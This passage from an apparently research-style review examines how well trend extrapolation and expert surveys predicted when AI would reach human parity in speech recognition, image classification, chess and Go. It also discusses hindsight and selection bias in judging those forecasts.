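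Ten more years of data made the forecast worse. Even on the generous assumption that software had already reached 14% in 2010, the date in the third row is at least six years late. A forecaster who looked only at the years after 2000 would have expected to wait decades, or forever if the curve seemed flat. By 2013 the long trend gave 2028, because the slow years had reduced the average slope and the first gains from neural networks were still too small to restore it.

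The last row uses the rate from ImageNet, where error had been falling by about a quarter each year. There was a reasonable argument for this, since the same kind of network had started to improve results in both fields, but a forecaster in 2013 had to choose that rate over the trend in 16 years of speech data. By 2015 the choice was easy, because IBM's 8.0% meant that Switchboard error had fallen by about 24% a year since 2013. At that rate, software would match Microsoft's transcribers in 2016.

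### What speech researchers expected

The speech researcher Roger Moore surveyed attendees at a leading speech recognition workshop in 1997 and then every six years. Attendees received a list of statements and wrote the year in which they expected each to become true, or an X for "never" (Moore, 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). The twelfth statement was that speech recognition would be as accurate as the average individual human transcriber.

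*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) reports the answers from the first four surveys, and a later paper of the same title (Moore and Marxer, 2023) adds those from the fifth.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 23 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 27 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 26 | 19% |
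| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 15 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 0% |

If Microsoft's 2016 result counts as reaching human parity, the 1997 survey's median forecast of 2020 was four years too late, and the 2009 survey's median of 2035 was 19 years too late, although it was made only seven years before the result. Researchers had watched progress slow between the two surveys, and their median forecast moved 15 years later. The 2009 respondents with the longest careers were no more optimistic or pessimistic than the rest, so experience in the field doesn't seem to explain why forecasts differed.

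The medians may reflect how people answer such questions more than they reflect the prospects for speech recognition. In each of the first three surveys, the median prediction put human-level accuracy 23 to 27 years away. Across all the statements, the most common answers in both 1997 and 2003 were dates about ten years ahead. One person in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", and added that this had been "valid 25 years ago, and will remain valid for the next 25 years".

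Scoring these forecasts against 2016 isn't entirely fair, because the statement named no test. More than four years after Microsoft's announcement, the 2021 respondents still gave a median of 2030, so most of them evidently had something broader than Switchboard in mind, though there were only 21 of them. Even the broader reading doesn't justify the answer "never", which some respondents gave in 2003 and 2009. That answer had nearly vanished by 2015, when some respondents pointed out that companies were already claiming human-level performance on particular tasks.

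Outsiders could not have used the first survey until Moore released its results eight years later. The attendees had found the results surprisingly negative and worried about how funding agencies would react, so they agreed not to publish them.

### How many hours of speech would be enough

Moore also extrapolated from the amount of training data. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, took published results for software that transcribed broadcast news and plotted the error against the logarithm of the hours of speech used to train it. The points lay close to a straight line.

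In one series, the error rate was 26.4% after 8 hours of training speech and 21.0% after 140 hours, so each tenfold increase in data removed about 4.3 percentage points. At that rate, removing the remaining 21 points would take almost five more tenfold increases, for a total of roughly 10 million hours. Other series gave lower totals, the lowest about 600,000 hours.

Moore compared these totals with how much speech people hear. By rough estimates, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours and an 80-year-old about 150,000. Software that learned from 10,000 hours would still get 10 to 20% of words wrong, and getting close to zero errors would take 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that collecting more data would not be enough and that researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour.

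A target of zero errors makes the task look harder than it was, since people make mistakes too. With a target error rate of 4%, the estimate falls from 10 million hours of recordings to about 1.2 million. That is still an enormous amount, and the calculation doesn't give a date because it leaves out how fast researchers would collect recordings.

Better methods changed the slope, as Moore said they would have to, so his conclusion held up much better than his lines did. IBM and Microsoft each trained their acoustic models on about 2,000 hours of speech. On Moore's lines, that much data would leave an error of roughly 12 to 16% on broadcast news. Both companies got below 6% on Switchboard, where the speech is less formal and the sound quality worse. But a forecaster could not have used Moore's plot to predict when the slope would change.

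Other researchers disagreed with him at the time. Dusan and Rabiner (2005) describe a field divided between those who thought more speech data would close the gap with people and those who wanted radical changes, possibly inspired by human hearing. Both groups were partly right, since the new networks also needed plenty of data. In Microsoft's tests, one such network had an error rate of 7.7% after training on 300 hours of speech and 6.6% after training on the full 2,000.

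### Microsoft's claim

Microsoft added the NIST test to its weekly batch of transcription work without comment, so the transcribers did not know anyone was measuring them. One person typed each transcript from scratch, and a second corrected it while listening to the recording. The transcribers heard the same short clips as the software, one speaker at a time, so they could not follow the conversation.

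When Microsoft announced the result in October 2016, the software's error rate was 5.9%, the same as the transcribers', according to Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy*. In the February 2017 revision, the software led by 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words on a test of 21,400. The software made 29 errors by writing an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had only hesitated, which is more than its entire lead over the transcribers.

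Stolcke and Droppo, both members of the Microsoft team, found in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that the difference was not statistically significant. They also checked whether the software made stranger mistakes than people did. At a speech conference, they showed visitors a correct transcript beside one by a person and one by the software, and asked which was the human's. The visitors, many of whom worked with speech technology, were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, hardly better than guessing.

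Like the first ImageNet crossing, Microsoft's result came from a combination of programs. Its individual systems all had higher error rates than the transcribers, ranging from 6.4 to 7.7% on Switchboard. The combination also depended heavily on language models. Adding neural language models cut one system's error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%, a larger improvement than combining the systems gave.

### IBM's reply

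Saon and colleagues thought 5.9% was too high an error rate for people and ran their own measurement with the transcription company Appen. They picked transcribers who had done well on earlier projects and taught them the conventions used in the official transcripts. Three people worked independently, listening to each passage three or four times, and a fourth, more senior transcriber corrected all three versions.

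| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1, alone | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| Transcriber 2, alone | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Transcriber 3, alone | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Transcriber 1, corrected | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2, corrected | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3, corrected | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| IBM's software | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM used the second transcriber's corrected scores as the human level and concluded that nobody had reached parity on either collection. This standard is demanding because it uses the best of three transcribers, chosen by their results on the test itself, after someone else has checked the work. Working alone, the three averaged 5.7% on Switchboard, slightly worse than IBM's software, and 7.9% on CallHome. Moore's surveys set the standard at the average individual transcriber. By that standard, IBM's figures show that software had matched humans on Switchboard but was still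 well behind on CallHome.

The two companies' estimates of human error differed most on CallHome, where Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3%. Saon and colleagues found that IBM's transcribers left out far fewer words. Stolcke and Droppo suggest this was because IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation and get used to unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. If so, Microsoft's figure measures how well people transcribe isolated clips. The figure was a fair benchmark for software that also worked on isolated clips, but it underestimates how well people can transcribe.

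Saon and colleagues' own results suggest that parity on CallHome was closer than the "distant dream" they called it. IBM's error rate there had fallen from 12.2% to 10.3% in about a year, and at that rate it would have reached the best transcriber's 6.8% in about two and a half years. On Switchboard, the same calculation gives five months.

Their second objection was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers in the test also appeared in the training recordings, so the software might have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by comparing error rates for the two groups of speakers. Microsoft's software had an error rate of 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the other four, but the human transcribers, who had never trained on any of them, had rates of 6.0% and 7.7%. The four were apparently harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to rule out a modest advantage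 for the software.

### Which human score, and which year

Older measurements of human error differed even more. Lippmann's 4% has no published source, but he describes the method. Court reporters and temporary staff typed the transcripts. Linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 words, listening repeatedly and voting on the difficult passages, and found an average error of 4%.

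The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings, later compared transcripts of calls from NIST's 2003 test. Very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1 to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. Disagreement isn't quite the same as error, but the careful transcribers' figure is close to Lippmann's. IBM's 2017 software had an error rate of 8.0% on the 2003 test, which is lower than the quick transcribers' figure but almost twice that of the careful ones.

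| Human score on conversations between strangers | When software reached it |
|---|---|
| Quick transcribers, 9.6% | by 2015 |
| Microsoft's transcribers, 5.9% | October 2016 |
| Average of IBM's transcribers working alone, 5.7% | March 2017 |
| IBM's best transcriber, corrected, 5.1% | after March 2017, by 2022 |
| Lippmann's figure, 4% | not by 2022 under the official scoring |

The software results in this table are for NIST's 2000 Switchboard recordings, but the first and last human scores come from other calls, so those two rows are less certain. Even so, the choice of human score shifts the date by at least seven years. All the human scores describe trained people doing their job properly, and they differ mainly in how much time and help those people had. Stolcke and Droppo similarly note that a company could always hire more transcribers or let them confer, and they ask where to draw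 the line.

Microsoft's team later moderated its claim, changing its paper's title from "achieving" parity to *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and describing the paper's human error rate as that of commercial bulk transcription. With that qualification, the 2016 date is well supported.

### Noise, accents and several speakers

Parity on Switchboard applies to American telephone calls with one speaker on each line. The software's accuracy could drop sharply outside those conditions, as it did on CallHome. In two CallHome recordings a second person joined in on the same line, and Microsoft's software, which treated each line as a single voice, got 37.5% and 64.7% of those speakers' words wrong. IBM's software made 87% more errors on CallHome than on Switchboard, while its best human transcriber made only a third more.

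Saon and colleagues attribute part of this to the training data, which consisted almost entirely of calls between strangers. They also tested their system on four other sets of telephone calls that researchers had not used for over a decade and so were less likely to have tuned software to. Error rates on these sets ranged from 7.1% to 8.3%, and IBM considered an average of about 8% across all its tests more realistic than 5.5%.

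Lippmann's comparisons from the 1990s show how differently noise and accent could affect people and software. In one study, researchers added the noise of a car at 60 miles an hour to recordings of people reading newspaper sentences. At the highest noise level, people got about 1% of words wrong, while the software got 12.8% wrong after adjusting to the noise and over 40% without adjusting. Switching from a good microphone to a cheap one raised software error from 6.6% to about 24%, and human error from 0.4% to 0.8%.

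In a study with American and British speakers, native listeners had an error rate of 2.6%, and three good speech recognisers averaged 12.6%. A fourth, built for American speech, had an error rate of 5.2% on the American speakers, but nobody tested it on the British ones. A test with a single accent would have made the gap between software and people look much smaller.

These results show why a forecaster needed a separate human score and a separate trend for each condition. The parity claims provided neither for noise or accents. The results are too old, however, to show how much noise or accents affected the software of 2016, let alone later systems. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) were still sceptical of the very low error rates that researchers reported on standard tests of conversation.

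The standard test, Switchboard, had faults. By 2022 the best published error rate on it was 4.3%. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, corrected mistakes in the official transcripts and changed the scoring rules, which lowered the record to 2.3%. Nearly half of the errors in the earlier record had therefore come from the test or its scoring. Human scores would presumably improve too under the new rules, so the 2.3% can't be compared with the 4%, 5.1% or 5.9% that earlier researchers measured for people.

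## Studies that compare progress across domains, 2012 to 2025

The record in each of the four fields supports several dates, depending on which years and which human score a forecaster uses. Researchers who compared progress across fields mostly asked whether performance improves smoothly, not when it would reach human level. A curve is smooth if each new result lies close to the line through the earlier ones. A smooth curve gives a good date only if it also keeps its slope until it reaches human level and the forecaster knows what that level is.

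### Steady progress in six fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected performance records for software that plays chess and Go, factors large numbers, simulates physical systems, plans production and staffing, learns from data, or checks whether a logical formula can be true. Performance tended to improve in small steps. Better algorithms contributed at least half as much as faster hardware, and in some fields as much.

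Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone a year over three. Grace did not compare forecasts with outcomes, but these rates can be used to project dates. If Go programs had gained one grade a year from their ranks in December 2013, when the study appeared, they would have reached champion level in mid-2017 on Nick Wedd's scale, almost exactly when Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo, and in 2021 on DeepMind's scale.

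Steady averages also hid uneven results on particular tests. Programs that check logical formulas became 5 to 15% faster a year, but on randomly generated formulas they became much faster at solving the hardest ones and slower at most of those that had taken under a second. In a yearly Go challenge against strong young players, the programs' record improved by four handicap stones in one year and did not improve over another three years. Programs reach human level on particular tests, so a forecaster needs the past results for the test in question.

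Grace's figures for machine learning show accuracy levelling off. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that software for vision and language usually stopped improving well below human ability. Roger Moore, who surveyed speech researchers, wrote in 2012 that error rates on conversational speech seemed to be settling at between 20 and 50%. These curves were also smooth, and extending them would have suggested that software would never match people. Yet software reached the usual human baseline for images in 2015 and for speech in 2016. AI Impacts later noted that Grace's 2013 findings came before progress in machine learning sped up.

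### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. The rule for measuring them, from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is

size of jump in years = (new level − last level) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last result

If a technology reached 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers used their judgement to decide when the earlier trend began and whether it was linear or exponential. They counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large.

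AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress and 15 had a large one. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are at best a rough upper limit for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and ImageNet, had a jump of ten years or more.

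The only notable jump AI Impacts found in chess was equal to four years of progress and came in 2008, when the organisers of the Swedish list introduced faster computers and a much stronger program together. According to Grace, the average program on the list gained 120 points from the change, about two years of progress at the list's earlier rate. Ratings then barely rose until the end of 2012, by which time the old trend line had caught up. The list covers programs on standard hardware, so it provides no evidence about whether Deep Blue's win in 1997 came early.

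AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares the gain from AlexNet, the University of Toronto's 2012 neural network, with earlier progress. The gain equals three years of progress at the earlier rate if error normally falls in a straight line, four if it falls by a constant percentage each year, and six if the reciprocal of the error rises steadily.

All three figures are well below ten years, but a forecaster who extended the 2010 and 2011 results at a constant percentage would have predicted a date 14 years too late. The jump accounts for only four of those years. The other ten came from the faster progress that followed, which the measure leaves out. A forecast can therefore be very wrong even in a field that passes this test for smoothness.

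Whether a jump is found also depends on how often new measurements appear. AI Impacts did not study Go, but AlphaGo's ratings allow the same calculation. At a rate of 0.8 grades a year, AlphaGo was 16 years of progress ahead of Crazy Stone by May 2017. Three successive versions contributed gains of about seven, three and six years. AI Impacts' rule compares each result only with the one before, so none of these gains would count as a jump of ten years.

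The rule also gives a jump of zero when a field makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once. Speech recognition followed a milder version of this pattern, and its slow years were enough to make forecast dates far too late.

### Years spent within the human range

AI Impacts also estimated how long machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans. The figures for chess and ImageNet come from AI Impacts, and the figure for Go comes from Grace. The figures for draughts and StarCraft, a strategy video game, come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

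| Task | Start and end of the range | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to above the human record | 1957 to 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | beginner to level with the champion | about 1956 to 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | beginner to the top-ranked player | before 1987 to 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to strong professional | 1998 to 2018 | 20 or 21 |
| ImageNet | median untrained person to practised annotator | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

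These figures are rough. The early Go ranks are informed guesses, and the starting date for StarCraft comes from private conversations with programmers. The ranges also differ between domains. An untrained person on ImageNet has a lifetime of practice at recognising objects, unlike a beginner at chess, and the ImageNet range ends at one practised annotator instead of a world champion. On the stricter test that Vasudevan and colleagues used, software first passed the best of five trained people in 2022, so the crossing would have taken ten years. The project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to measure more of these times but changed direction, mostly for practical reasons.

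Even so, the spread is too large to be an accident of definition. The length of a crossing depends on the width of the human range and on how fast machines move through it:

warning time = width of the human range / yearly gain

This is the usual formula for a crossing date, starting from the bottom of the human range. The table uses Grace's rates for chess and Go, and a constant yearly percentage for ImageNet.

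| Human range | Yearly gain | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 800 to 2851 | 50 points | 41 years |
| Chess, 2200 to 2851 | 50 points | 13 years |
| Go, 30 kyu to professional 9 dan (38 grades) | 1 grade | 38 years |
| Go, 1 dan to professional 9 dan (8 grades) | 1 grade | 8 years |
| ImageNet, 19% to 5.1% error | falls by 8.5% | 15 years |
| ImageNet, 19% to 5.1% error | falls by 30% | 4 years |
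| ImageNet, 19% to 3% error | falls by 30% | 5 years |

Software would have taken 15 years to cross the human range on ImageNet at the rate of progress between the first two contests. It took about three years because progress sped up just as software entered the range. Forecasters had even less warning, because Andrej Karpathy published his human score only five months before Microsoft beat it.

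When AI crosses the range of human performance slowly, forecasters have time to correct their mistakes. Chess programs made almost no progress between 1968 and 1973, but anyone who concluded that they would never improve had another 24 years to revise the forecast. On ImageNet, only two more contests took place between the first result within the human range and the one that passed the human threshold. Errors in the threshold also matter more when AI crosses the range quickly. Raising the chess threshold by 100 points delays the date of passing it by two years out of 41, while lowering the human error rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 3% delays it by a year and a half out of a total warning of four years.

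But forecasters can have years of warning and still misjudge when AI will reach human level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson) looks at detecting an eye disease from photographs. The first automated system, in 1996, was already just below the level of specialists, and Google's software matched them in 2016. (Johnson says AI took about ten years to cross the human range, although these dates are 20 years apart.) A forecaster who saw how close the first system came would probably have expected parity much sooner.

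### Computing power and researchers

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by a roughly constant amount. The gain was 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. In three-day temperature forecasts, the average error fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

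These studies fitted curves to the whole record, including years after AI reached human level, and did not test any predicted dates. Their results can still be used to estimate how far off a date from such a curve would typically be.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Number of observations | 31 | 104 |
| Share of variation that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |
| Average gain per year, in Elo points | 37.6 | 84 |
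| Typical distance from the fitted line, in Elo points | 180 | 396 |
| The same distance in years of progress | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Computing power explains far more of the variation in ratings in chess than in Go, yet both trend lines have a typical error of about five years. The share of variation explained depends on how large the scatter around the line is compared with the full range of ratings, from novice programs to superhuman ones. The error in years depends on how large the scatter is compared with the yearly gain. Go had more scatter but also faster progress, so its error in years was similar to that of chess. Five years may overstate the error for record-setting programs, since the data also include weaker ones. It may understate the error for a forecaster, who would not have had the later results used to fit the line.

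The chess figures also seem to contradict Grace's estimate that hardware provided about half of the gains. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase is worth 34 points a year, or 90% of the average gain. But software improved over the same years, so comparing progress with computing power alone attributes the gains from both to hardware. If a doubling of speed is worth 40 points, as Deep Blue's result suggested, hardware accounts for 19 points a year, or half. Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation by citing engineers' experiments, which show that more computing power helps but not that it produced 90% of the gain.

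To predict a date from this relationship, a forecaster would also have had to predict how much computing power the best program would use. That was no easier than predicting its rating, because IBM's chess machines doubled in speed about twice as often as the long-run trend implied.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, added the number of researchers. Their model is

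output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here K is the total stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant jobs, and A is a constant estimated separately for each measure of progress. The study took the exponents from the share of research organisations' output that goes to staff pay, rather than fitting them to the data. With these exponents, doubling computing power alone raises output by only about 15%, which helps to explain why research papers and patents doubled every ten years while computing power doubled every two.

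The model explains 79% of the variation in chess ratings, 71% in language modelling and 66% in image classification. Douglas and Verstyuk tested how well it fits, but not whether it could have predicted when AI would reach human level. The pattern of its errors is discouraging because the model's line rises too slowly, especially for chess, where ratings tended to lie below it in earlier years and above it later. The model also assumes that AI research uses a constant share of all computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk doubt this, noting that the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips run most modern AI, rose from 3% of US spending on computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to foresee that shift.

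### Reviews of dated predictions

Reviews of past predictions examine dates, but mostly for AI that matches people at thinking in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew on 257 predictions made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for such AI. The dates varied widely, and the most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

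A steady trend should bring the expected date a year closer each year. Forecasts that stay about 20 years away therefore suggest that people are not extending a measured trend, and Moore's surveys of speech researchers showed a similar pattern. Because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, Armstrong and Sotala could identify the forecasts that had already failed but could not measure how far off the others were. Luke Muehlhauser also reviewed past forecasts in 2016. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite his review as the source for a poll on future progress at the Dartmouth conference, the 1950s meeting where AI research began.

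Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases. The Dartmouth organisers' plan would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its time, but it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, criticised the field with great foresight. Volunteers who checked Ray Kurzweil's predictions from 1999 found them surprisingly good, though his own assessment was inaccurate. The other two cases, John Searle's Chinese Room argument and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives of advanced AI, are more about what machines can or might do than when they will do it.

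Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are overconfident and that explicit models predict better than judgement does. The chess record only partly supports this. David Levy's curve came far closer to the actual date than his judgement did, but Feng-hsiung Hsu's judgement was closer than his team's calculation.

They also proposed testing those assumptions by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. They think Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, passes this test. The chess trend does less well because the date of the first match win depended on IBM continuing to fund Deep Blue. Go's date was less fragile than AlphaGo's sudden appearance suggests, since Zen was approaching champion level without DeepMind's help.

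## Selection and hindsight bias in judging what was foreseeable

Anyone who compares these forecasts with their outcomes already knows the outcomes. That knowledge causes hindsight bias and also affects which milestones, measures and forecasts people choose to examine. The resulting selection bias usually makes trend extrapolation look better than it is, but it can also make progress look more surprising than it was.

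### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in three experiments, reported in a 1975 paper that was later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that named one of the outcomes as the real one, and for three of the groups that sentence was false.

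Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading instead that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than people who did not know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

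The students also rated the relevance of each part of the account on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats received an average rating of 4.3 from students who did not know the result, 5.8 from those who had read of a British victory and 4.1 from those who had read of a Gurkha victory. People who know that Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 may likewise see the rise in chess ratings as the important evidence and pay little attention to the years from 1968 to 1973, when programs barely improved.

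Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points.

Fischhoff accepts that people can learn from an outcome and can reasonably judge it more probable afterwards. Deep Blue's win was a good reason to trust rating trends more. The mistake is to believe that one would have trusted them as much before the match.

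### Misremembered forecasts

People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students gave probabilities for 15 possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later, 116 of them had to recall their figures, without having been told in advance that they would.

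For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities, a share that could easily be due to chance.

The error could be large. According to the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, someone who had given an event a 20% chance remembered giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened, and about 20% if they thought it had not. Some points on those lines rest on very few answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

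Recollections deserve less weight than published forecasts, especially when they make the person look right. Michael Bowling's optimistic forecast for Go deserves less weight because it was reported only after AlphaGo's first win. Anders Kierulf's memory of having expected a longer wait is more credible, because hindsight bias would have made him remember expecting a shorter one.

Even published forecasts can change in later retellings. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues, including Murray Campbell, wrote that the next machine "will play at a 3400 level" if the relation between speed and strength held. In 1996 Campbell denied that the Deep Thought team had ever predicted a particular rating. His denial is defensible because the forecast was conditional, but readers need the original wording to judge that.

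Thompson and colleagues quote the Deep Blue team as expecting 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed. The 1990 article's rule of 200 points per ply is equivalent to about 257 points per tenfold increase. The team may have revised its estimate between the two statements. The lower figure would have given a projected rating of about 3200 for a machine a thousand times faster, so someone who knew only that figure would underestimate how far off the original projection was.

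### How well the experiments replicate

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, meaning that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than 73% of people who don't know it. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no difference among 431 Brazilians, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The third attempt, by Pinto (2024), also failed, but its summary is worded almost identically to that of Seda and colleagues, so the two failures may come from the same data.

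Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment from 1977 and found an effect of 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Before these replications, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. That equals about 0.35 standard deviations if the compared groups were the same size.

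The bias is therefore probably real but modest on average, and it seems to spread between related subjects. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment in which people's memories of their own estimates shifted after they learned the true values for other objects in the same domain. By analogy, someone who watched AlphaGo win might misremember what they had expected of speech recognition.

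### Chess and Go in retrospect

*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) calls progress in computer chess "inexorable", just after noting that a 1984 panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top player. Moravec's caption to a chart of machine ratings describes them as "rising steadily" from 1956 to 1997. Ratings did rise on average over those four decades, but in 1973 the latest results showed almost no progress, and nobody then knew how the curve would continue.

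Averages calculated today also include results from after computers reached human level. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 37.6 points a year covers 1957 to 2019, so more than a third of the period comes after Deep Blue's win. From 2006 onwards, the figure relies on championships in which computers played only each other.

Knowing the date can also make the causes look simpler than they were. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), by 1996 performance had improved enough for IBM to sponsor a match with Kasparov. This is correct but leaves out how close IBM came to cancelling the project.

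In Go, a line through the handicap results from 2008 to 2011 happens to give the right year, but the results up to 2014, which a forecaster would also have had by the time AlphaGo appeared, give a later date. Picking the earlier line because it gives the right year would not show that the date was foreseeable.

### Milestones that came late or not at all

Studies of past crossings usually include only thresholds that machines have reached. Suppose forecasters had predicted that machines would match people at each of ten tasks in the year 2000. Machines reached four of these thresholds within three years of 2000 but had not reached the other six by 2026. A study of only the four successes would report errors of three years or less, although six of the ten forecasts were wrong by at least 26 years.

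Selection bias arises even within speech recognition. A study that counted only the human word error rates that software has matched would include Microsoft's 5.9% and leave out Lippmann's 4%.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares nuclear power and solar panels, which both emerged in the 1950s as sources of electricity. Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, and for several decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. A study of only the technologies that became cheap would include solar but omit nuclear.

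Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case of an AI milestone arriving late. In October 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that one of the company's cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla missed that deadline. Ray Kurzweil's 1990 forecast about chess was correct, but others he made alongside it failed, including one about real-time translation of telephone calls, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects AI predictions.

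| Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: computer world chess champion | 1967 | first match win in 1997 |
| 1990 | Kurzweil: dictation replaces keyboards | 1990s | not on time |
| 1990 | Kurzweil: real-time translation of phone calls | 1990s | not on time |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues: machine beats Kasparov | perhaps 1992 | 1997 |
| 2000 | Trend in speech error rates: 4% on Switchboard | 2008 | not by 2022 |
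| 2016 | Musk: Tesla drives itself across the United States | end of 2017 | not on time |

Only the speech forecast extrapolated from yearly measurements. Most of the others were promises or guesses, so they are better evidence of people's optimism than of how badly trend lines predict.

### Fields with a lasting measure

Testing a trend requires a measure that stays the same for years. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would write music that critics valued, but no series of scores exists to show how close computers were. Farmer and Lafond face the same difficulty with products such as televisions, whose quality improved so much that prices from different decades are hard to compare.

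Chess had an unusually stable measure, unlike speech recognition, where NIST kept changing the test recordings. The fields that researchers can study afterwards are the ones with a good long record, so they are probably easier to forecast than AI in general.

### Thresholds chosen afterwards

In October 1997, participants in an online discussion, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, considered whether Deep Blue had fulfilled the old chess forecast. One thought it arguably had. Lee Daniel Crocker wanted to wait a few more years, because IBM had designed the machine to beat Kasparov in particular, and he thought it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a world championship.

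How good a forecast looks depends on the standard that people later adopted. Russell and Norvig's forecast was exactly right for the match, but not for the lasting superiority that AI Impacts dates to 2006. A hindcast can also rely on a threshold that nobody had at the time. For example, any ImageNet hindcast from 2012 that uses the 5.1% threshold relies on a figure measured two years later.

### Forecasts that people remember

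Gruetzemacher and colleagues present Russell and Norvig's chart as the most noteworthy success of trend extrapolation in AI. They call it an exception, but a reader who sees only the chart would not learn that another calculation had raised hopes for 1992.

Other forecasts have been almost forgotten. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021) mentions a 1963 prediction by the Soviet champion Mikhail Botvinnik that a Russian program would beat the world champion. Others, such as those in Roger Moore's 1997 survey of speech researchers, became public only years later.

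Reviewers can reduce this problem by collecting forecasts systematically, as Levy (1997) did for two decades of chess predictions. The collector's purpose can still affect how a forecast is presented. AGIRecord lists Kurzweil's chess forecast under the heading "Why it is considered incorrect", then explains that the forecast was correct but his others failed.

### How often some curve will fit

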